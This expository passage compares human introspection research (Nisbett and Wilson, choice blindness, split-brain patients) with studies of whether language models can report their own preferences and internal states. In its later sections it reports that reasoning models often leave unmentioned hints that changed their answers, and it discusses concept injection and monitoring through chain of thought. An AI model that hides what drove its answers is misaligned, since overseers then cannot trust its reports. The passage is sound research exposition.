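The second row matters because someone who chooses on one attribute can easily give an accurate report. If the tenant always takes the larger flat, her fitted weights are 1, 0 and 0. Any report that gives size the most weight and the other two attributes equal weight, such as 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, correlates perfectly with them. About half the participants in the studies of homes chose this way, compared with 15% in the film study. Leaving these participants out lowers the averages only slightly, so they do not account for most of the accuracy.

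Participants might also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. To check this, Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most important attributes. Among people who used more than one attribute, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People therefore had a good idea of how their main attributes compared when choosing homes, and a rougher one when choosing films. Errors like the tenant's were not large either. On a scale from −1 to 1, stated and fitted weights differed by an average of 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

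People knew less about their method of combining attributes than about how much they cared about each one. They named the whole method correctly two to three times as often as expected by chance, but most got at least one shortcut wrong. People's reports about their movements also became less accurate as the questions moved from strategy to mechanism, and the method is closer to mechanism than the weights are.

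Individuals' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including participants' scores on a self-insight questionnaire, predicted accuracy.

### What observers could work out

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants had inside knowledge by pairing each observer with someone who had already chosen. The observer saw every pair of options and which one the chooser had picked, then answered the same questions about the chooser. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

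Choosers still did better than observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the correct method. An attentive stranger can therefore work out much of what people know about their choices of homes, but much less of what they know about their choices of films.

The choosers had an advantage only over human observers. The fitted weights came entirely from the choices, so an outsider with the right software could have recovered them, and in this sense the choosers knew nothing that their choices did not reveal. But the choosers were not statisticians either, so they must have had an easier way of finding out their weights than the observers did. For example, a woman who decided at the start that she could not live with traffic noise can remember making that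 decision.

She might also be relying on a theory about herself, such as that she is someone who hates small homes. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have reported their weights more accurately, and observers of a similar age and background should have guessed better. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern. They acknowledge that this does not settle the question, and propose changing how people choose in a way those people could not predict, then checking whether they can report the change.

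Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44, about half the true figure. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. However, the specialists were right about how many participants would name their method correctly, predicting 36%.

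The task may have helped people to know their own weights. A table lists the attributes for them, whereas someone viewing a real flat may never notice that the smell of coffee affected her. The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. The study shows that people can know their weights under these conditions. Earlier studies may have underestimated this ability because they fitted a weighted sum to the choices of people who were deciding in a simpler way.

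### Giving models random preferences

Researchers can more easily change how a model chooses. Plunkett and colleagues used fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a fairly small set of examples. They invented choices for 100 characters, each making one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a flat or Thor choosing a refrigerator. Every decision involved five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. The training examples showed 50 choices by each character but did not include the weights.

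The researchers trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both learned the preferences well. The weights fitted to their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights used to generate the examples. The researchers then showed the models further pairs of options and asked them to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without choosing between the options. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices.

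The weights that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. When the original models, which had never seen the examples, answered the same questions, their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights. Knowing what people usually want from a flat therefore helped very little in guessing this Macbeth's preferences.

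Next, the researchers trained each model to report its weights by showing it the correct ones for half the characters. They tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had not seen the correct answers for the characters in the test, so they had learned something general about answering such questions. Part of what they learned may have been how to use the scale, since the examples included many strongly negative weights.

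The improvement also carried over to preferences that the researchers had not taught. They presented 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and let the models decide what each would like. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could use the same common sense to choose Valjean's cereal and to guess what mattered in the choice. The questions also had the same form as before, so the experiment does not show that this training would help a model describe other processes, such as how it does arithmetic.

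### Reports of broader tendencies

The method came from Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who tested whether models could describe general tendencies they had learned from examples. They fine-tuned models on choices that were consistently risky or consistently cautious, without any words describing the pattern. The models then described their attitude to risk with significant accuracy. A model trained to write insecure code likewise described its code as insecure.

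A description such as "risk-seeking" has few possible values, so a model can get it right more easily than a set of five weights. But Betley's experiments and Plunkett's share a problem, which *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) explains. Fine-tuning might separately teach a model to take risks and to call itself a risk-taker. The description would then be accurate and caused by training, but it would not depend on the tendency it describes. Similarly, a recruit at a firm of daring traders might start taking risks, and also start calling himself a risk-taker because traders generally do, without noticing anything about his own trades.

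Betley and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether their models were introspecting. To show that such reports are grounded, researchers need evidence that the choice and the report draw on the same thing inside the model.

### Later tests on open models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that evidence in models whose internals anyone can examine. They repeated the preference training on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns). All five learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between fitted and intended weights, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately.

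Accurate reports came well after accurate choices. Early in training, a version of the 32-billion-parameter model with adjusted training settings already chose well (0.82), but its reported and fitted weights correlated at only about 0.25. Later, its choices had improved slightly, to 0.92, and its reports had reached 0.83. It had received no training in reporting, so a model can pass the trained GPT-4o's score through longer training on the choices alone.

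This does not happen reliably. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to run opposite to their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why. They also trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version produced accurate reports, but all the other runs that learned to choose well scored 0.3 or lower on reporting. In Gemma, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor.

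The large Qwen model's reports were fairly accurate when it could reason in writing before answering, even at the stage when its direct answers were poor. The researchers tried this with only one training run. The model might have considered a few sample choices and worked out the weights from them, much as a typist can locate a letter by imagining typing it.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that accurate reporting depends on where in the network a preference is stored. The layers run in order, so a report can use only information from earlier layers. In models that reported accurately, the newly trained parts mattered most at layer 38 of 64, both for choosing and for reporting. In models that reported badly, they still mattered most for reporting at layer 38, but they mattered most for choosing at layer 49, which may be too late for the report to use.

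An experiment on a smaller model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, supports this explanation. The model could not report its weights after researchers trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced it to store the preferences in those layers. Training only later layers did not have this effect.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair had learned the same character's preferences from the same data, but only one could report them accurately. The researchers scored how similar the parts each model used for choosing were to the parts it used for reporting, with 1 meaning the same pattern. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. In the accurate reporters, switching on a few of the parts that mattered most for one task also restored much of their behaviour on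 the other.

This counts against the worry that training had taught the choice and the description separately. But the evidence is about groups, because the scores of individual models overlapped. A model that reports accurately but has a low score might be confabulating correctly. Even a shared preference does not show that a model observes itself choosing. A person can recall that she likes quiet flats without watching herself pick one, and Singh and colleagues note that the reports in Plunkett's experiments may likewise come from stored self-knowledge.

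### Why the human and model scores are hard to compare

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 with one of about 0.80 in people, and conclude that the two are similarly accurate. But the figure for people is an average of separate correlations, one for each participant, while each figure for the models is a single correlation across all 500 weights of all 100 characters. If one person calls everything important and another calls everything trivial, this lowers a pooled correlation but not their separate ones. When Morris and colleagues analysed all their participants' weights together, the standardised coefficients, which are roughly comparable to correlations, were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. By that measure, the trained models did about as well as people.

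The tasks differed in ways that could favour either side. The people were reporting their own tastes, had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them. The models were reporting the random tastes of invented characters and had no record of their choices. But the models' best scores came after they had seen correct answers for other characters, while the people were given no practice at reporting. Many people also chose on a single attribute, a pattern that the characters' random weights would almost never produce.

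Unlike the people, the models were also not compared with observers who had seen their choices. Nobody yet knows how well one language model could estimate another's weights after reading its choices.

A closer human counterpart would be someone who learns unfamiliar weights from examples. In 2006, David Lagnado and colleagues had people predict the weather from combinations of cards, telling them after each guess whether they were right. The cards were only partly reliable, so people had to learn gradually how much weight to give each one. They learned the task and reported accurately how much they were relying on each card. But the researchers questioned them as they learned, which gave them a reason to keep track, whereas the models got no questions about their weights until they had learned the preferences.

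## People's explanations when the experimenter knows the cause

Fitted weights only estimate what influenced a person's choices. Experimenters can get firmer ground truth by changing one thing for only some participants, so that a reliable difference between the groups must come from that change. They then ask the participants why they acted as they did.

### Maier's swinging cord

Norman Maier used a version of this method in a 1931 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. People soon found solutions such as lengthening a cord, but Maier kept asking for another way. Once they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one of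 the cords swinging as he walked past. They then tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other, typically within 45 seconds.

When Maier asked where the idea had come from, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

Even those people may have been guessing. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord did not help anyone solve the problem. He showed some people this useless hint before he set the cord swinging, and all of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging had not. Twirling a weight looks more like the solution, which involves tying a weight to a cord, so it is a more believable source for the idea.

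One participant, a psychology professor, said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he probably did picture monkeys, and that this may have helped him. He could report a thought he had on the way to the answer, as an adult can remember the intermediate results of a sum, but he did not know what had prompted the thought. Nisbett and Wilson also point out that all this evidence comes from one type of puzzle, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

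### Detergents and stockings

Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran their own studies on more ordinary judgments. In one, 81 male students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

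Some of these explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students give the expected word without a cue and 20% give it with one, about half of the cued students who give it would have done so anyway. A student whose mother uses Tide could be one of them. The experiment shows that the students as a group overlooked a real influence, but it doesn't show which students did.

When Nisbett and Wilson asked the students directly whether the word pairs had affected them, about a third said the pairs probably had. For each expected word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many had been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%. If the estimates are right, 0% means that none of the students who were influenced recognised it, and 244% means that more than half of those who reported an influence were wrong.

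The best-known of these studies came about by accident, while the researchers were testing whether the smell of clothes affects people's opinion of the clothes. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance.

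Newell and Shanks argue that these shoppers may have understood their choices. They build on an objection that Smith and Miller made in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). People usually examined the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair to the one before unless it seems worse. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one, on the far right. Her rule concerns quality, and position matters only because it determines the order she looks in. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

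Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar cause, that shoppers hold off from choosing the first things they see. But they did not ask the shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the one before, so nobody knows whether the shoppers used this rule or could have described it.

Even if the shopper did use it, she was wrong about some things. Position made a difference, since she would have picked another pair if the stockings had been in a different order. If she said her pair was better made than the rest, that was false too. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On this view, the shopper could know how she decided without knowing why her way of deciding favoured the right-hand pair. That is a reasonable defence of introspection, but asking her still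 wouldn't tell a shop manager why the stockings on the right were selling.

### The theory of shared explanations

People also make the opposite mistake and credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact.

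Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their reactions with general theories of cause and effect, many of which they share with others in their culture. For example, a messy crib seems likely to make a sad scene sadder, but a pair of stockings' position on a table doesn't seem like a reason to prefer it. If people answer this way, an outsider who knows only the basic facts should give much the same answers, including the wrong ones.

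Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and judge how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected their judgments, and observers who had not seen the file said how such details would affect theirs.

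| Judgment | Correlation between readers' reports and the true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers guessed just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgments, both groups' answers had little relation to the true effects. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, so the exact figures mean little.

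Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people often, though not always, can't report accurately what influenced a judgment. In their view, people may answer from causal theories instead of remembering the process, and when they are right it is because the theory happens to fit. They expected people to be right when the real influence was noticeable and plausible, as when a man dislikes a stranger who walked up and hit him. They also accepted that people know things about themselves that observers do not, such as what they are attending to, feeling or planning.

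On this theory, an accurate report does not by itself show awareness, so Nisbett and Wilson proposed crediting people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation. This is an early use of an observer baseline. They applied the same reasoning to the studies of attribute weights that Slovic and Lichtenstein had reviewed, which they considered almost the only evidence of accurate reports. The participants in those studies were mostly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who could have been repeating rules they had learned in training.

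Their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because they deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit that they were bad at predicting what would influence people. Most of the things they expected to matter had no effect, while many others influenced people unexpectedly.

### Averages and individuals

Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Bellows had analysed averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, and both of them know it. The average effect and the average report will both be close to zero, so the analysis will not show that both women were right. Smith and Miller therefore compared each woman's ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they found small but significant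 correlations.

Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence that the women had access to their own mental processes. But a woman who liked the applicant for any reason might have assumed that everything in the file had helped, and her reports would then have matched her high ratings without any special insight.

Critics also argued that participants had no fair chance to notice what had influenced them, because each saw only one version of the situation. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a film of a teacher with a European accent who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his appearance, accent and mannerisms irritating. They said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact his coldness had made the traits seem irritating. The researchers discovered this by comparing the two groups, which no single student could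 do.

According to MacCoun, Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that people in ordinary life meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never two who are physically identical and differ only in warmth. They also said that people who saw several versions could work out what influenced them by watching how their own answers changed, as any observer could. This reply supports using the design to study everyday explanations. It does not show that the students were unable to notice such an influence under better conditions, and Nisbett and Wilson said that their studies could not prove this.

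Later researchers scored individuals' accuracy, with mixed results. Peter White (1980) had people rate how much they liked a series of fictitious characters. People who explained what had influenced them straight afterwards were more accurate on some traits than those who answered a week later, which suggests that the first group used memory as well as general theories. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence that memory had helped. It also found no support for his claim in a new experiment with 51 students.

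Wright and Rip (1981) had 140 high-school students and their parents rank imaginary colleges, then say how desirable they found each feature and guess what the other members of their family would say. People described their own preferences more accurately than their relatives did. This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than being more accurate than a stranger, since relatives have known the person for years. Weiss and Brown, on the other hand, had women record their mood and possible influences on it, such as the weather, every day for two months. At the end, the women's opinions about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the weights fitted to their daily records and were almost the same as observers' guesses.

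The difference in tasks may explain why the results disagree. Someone ranking colleges by a list of features can decide how much she cares about each one, as could the people who chose between homes in the study by Morris and colleagues. But people don't decide how much the weather will affect their mood. Paying closer attention does not necessarily help. MacCoun asked some people to think aloud while they judged descriptions of others, told another group to attend carefully, and gave the rest no special instructions. Their reports were somewhat accurate, but no group was significantly more accurate than another.

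Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation of the observers' success also has a problem. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that agreement between participants and observers cannot settle whether participants have access to their own thinking. A participant might know from introspection that good credentials made the applicant seem intelligent, while an observer reaches the same conclusion by common sense. Agreement therefore provides no evidence of privileged access, but it does not rule it out. The case for shared theories is stronger when both groups make the same mistake, as they did about the messy crib.

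### Explanations from split-brain patients

In a few surgical patients, researchers can be fairly sure that an individual's explanation is false. To stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. After the operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, but not the left hemisphere, which in most people controls speech.

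In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he readily answered, as though stating a fact, that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow, so he explained the shovel in a way that fitted the claw.

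Gazzaniga came to believe that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of behaviour even when it lacks information about the cause. P.S.'s case is weak evidence for a claim about everyone. Few people have had this operation, and their brains may be unusual after years of severe epilepsy. P.S. could also understand a good deal of language with his right hemisphere, which is uncommon among these patients.

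The operation had also removed information that is normally available. Someone with an intact brain who chose the shovel could have said that she had seen snow. The case of P.S. shows that a person can fluently explain an action when the speaking hemisphere has no access to its true cause, but not how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are still connected.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

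Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, elicited false explanations from healthy people. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only in interviews afterwards. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

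After most of the other swaps, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned details that could not have influenced them. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen was not wearing any. Smith and Miller's objection to averages does not apply here, because the experimenter knows which face each person picked.

Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it.

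In the original experiment, raters who did not know which trials had involved a swap found no difference in how specific, sure or enthusiastic people sounded when explaining swapped and real choices, though people inventing reasons might be expected to sound less so. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked for subtler differences. They collected explanations from another 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps, and used computers to compare the words and meanings in 163 explanations of swapped choices with those in 228 explanations of real ones. Again they found very few differences. Even when the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, a participant might praise a woman's eyes whether or not he had chosen her.

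This means that a listener cannot use fluency, detail or confidence to tell a remembered reason from an invented one, though it does not prove that people also invent their reasons for real choices. One participant may remember that he liked a woman's eyes, while another looks at the photograph in his hand and assumes that he must have liked them. Both would give the same reason with equal confidence.

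The participants also had little reason to remember their choices. In the second experiment, they chose between two strangers 15 times, with four seconds for each choice. A person who had spent months choosing a house would surely notice if the agent gave them a different one.

The typists who took the blame for errors they had not made similarly believed what they saw on the screen over what their fingers had done. People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong movement. So people do not decide whether an outcome was their choice simply by remembering what they preferred.

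### Asking people more carefully

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, 2013) repeated the photograph experiment but had an expert interviewer help participants describe some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions but can become aware of it through particular mental acts that a skilled interviewer can guide.

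The result shows that choice blindness depends heavily on how researchers question people. It is weaker evidence that the interviews revealed how people had decided. To notice a swap, a participant only has to remember which face she chose, and talking about her choice could have strengthened that memory. She might correctly reject the wrong photograph and still be mistaken about why she had preferred the other one. To test whether her explanation was accurate, the researchers would have needed to control the reason for her choice as well as the photograph.

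### When confabulation is the best explanation

The explanations of swapped photographs are the clearest cases of confabulation in healthy people, because the experimenter knows what each person chose and the interviews suggest that participants were not pretending. P.S.'s explanation for choosing the shovel is about as clear a case, though his surgery caused the confabulation. The reports from Maier's participants are nearly as clear, since everyone who saw the useless hint credited it with their solution. But Maier knew the hint was useless only from its general effect on people, so he could not completely rule out that it had helped a particular participant.

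Confabulation is only one possible explanation for the stocking and detergent results. A student might have given his main reason for saying "Tide" and left out a minor one. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, which would be evasion rather than confabulation. Adair and Spinner argue that the findings could reflect participants' ideas about what the experimenter wanted. The studies also fall short of Newell and Shanks's standards for tests of awareness, because the questions came after the choice and may not have been about the rule people were using.

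Newell and Shanks conclude from their review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Some psychologists who replied to them assumed that decisions are unconscious unless someone shows otherwise. In their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell reject that assumption. They concede, however, that a person may work out even an accurate explanation after deciding, and that it is hard to show that the knowledge she reports led to the decision.

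Their response also cites Reed and colleagues' work on catching as evidence that people have rich and accurate knowledge of the cues they use. But Reed and colleagues suspected that even the catchers' correct answers came from picturing the ball's flight. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same results show self-knowledge or a theory that happens to be right, unless the experiment includes a case where the obvious theory gives the wrong answer.

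## Models' reports when the experimenter plants the cause

Nisbett and Wilson could show that word pairs had influenced their students as a group, but not which students had been influenced. Researchers can ask a language model the same question twice, changing one thing in the prompt the second time. If the answer changes, they know the edit affected that particular answer, and can check whether the model's explanation mentions what they changed.

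### Hints in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

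Young used the same types of hint on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each type of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. By comparison, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the swinging cord, but they had to remember it, whereas the hint was still in the models' input.

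These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young scored the same cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The rates also depend on the type of hint. Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints in order to argue against them and has less reason to mention helpful ones, which fit its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that how a cue reaches the model also matters.

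A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short. A keyword match may also show only that a model discussed the hint, not that it admitted following it.

### Why written reasoning is only partly a self-report

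A model can use its chain of thought to reach an answer as well as to explain it. It can write down the intermediate results that a person adding in her head would hold in memory. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task. If changing the text changes the answer, the text is part of how the model got there; otherwise, it may be little more than commentary.

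In these tests, the experimenter doesn't ask the model what influenced it. A model that works through a problem without mentioning the hint has left out a cause, as surgeons leave out steps when they describe a procedure, but it has not denied that cause. It comes closer to confabulating if it justifies the hinted answer with an argument it would not otherwise have accepted. Baker and others argue that even incomplete reasoning can help people monitor models, because it may still reveal the behaviour they are worried about.

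Acknowledging a hint is also poor evidence of privileged access. An outsider who reads the prompt and knows that models tend to follow suggestions could guess that the hint mattered. In a better test, the experimenter plants a cause that does not appear in the text.

### Adding a concept to Claude's activations

Concept injection is a test of this kind. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked Claude to talk about bread and recorded the activations in one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left roughly what was specific to bread. In a new conversation, he added this pattern to the same layer's activations without changing the text. If h is the original activations, v the pattern and α the chosen strength, the new activations are h + αv.

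The prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials. It then asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. Another model judged the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

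Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the commercially released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. That is a good result, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a one in 20 chance of achieving it.

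Claude usually missed weak injections. Strong ones could dominate the reply; when "dust" was injected, Claude described a faint speck of dust. Sometimes Claude didn't report a concept that had influenced its reply. When "ocean" was injected, it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Similarly, people whose hands had veered to correct for a tilted line reported that they had moved straight.

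### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. Internality requires that the model not infer its state from its own earlier text, so Claude had to report the injection before mentioning the concept.

The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about" in response to the question and finishes with "love" because of the stimulation. The statement is true, but the model may not have recognised anything about its state until it said the word.

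Asking a model whether it has an injected thought reduces this problem, because injecting a pattern for "bread" should make the model more likely to say "bread", not "yes". Morris and Plunkett therefore consider detection the strongest existing test of whether a report depends on the state it describes.

Lindsey also checked for simpler explanations. Injecting concepts did not make Claude Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Injecting a concept such as bread might also have led Claude to report an injected thought only because the report gave it an opening to mention bread. Lindsey therefore told it that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

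Another experiment resembles choice blindness. The researchers inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When they also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation. In choice blindness studies, people accepted most swapped photographs without any such tampering, but an unfamiliar face is much easier to mistake for one's own choice than a word that makes no sense.

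### Noticing an injection without knowing what it was

Anthropic does not release Claude's network, so outside researchers have repeated the experiment on models they can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials, of which there were 30 and 50 respectively. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time in any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%.

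When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

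Further experiments supported this conclusion. Including the concept's name earlier in the conversation helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected almost as many injections as when the injection continued, but it mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in later layers. Wrong names typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared 15 to 43 words in.

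Qwen may therefore have named the right concept mainly because the continuing injection pushed it towards that word, as in Lindsey's "love" example. If Claude works the same way, Lindsey's 20% may overstate how often it knew which concept was injected. The 20% may also understate how often Claude noticed an injection, because replies that named the wrong concept did not count.

Some of Qwen's detections may have come from a general tendency to say yes. At one setting, it said in 29% of usable replies that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely mainly on the layers where Qwen claimed injections of its own more often than it made these other claims.

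A model's denials can be misleading too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anything had been injected, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Typists' fingers likewise slowed after errors that the typists did not report. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection in the model's answers rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

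The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, out of about 3.17 for perfect identification. This suggests that the model had some access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection could make the right word more likely without the model recognising it.

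### What happens between the injection and the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. The researchers found features, called gates, that normally push the model to answer "No". An injected concept activates many other features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

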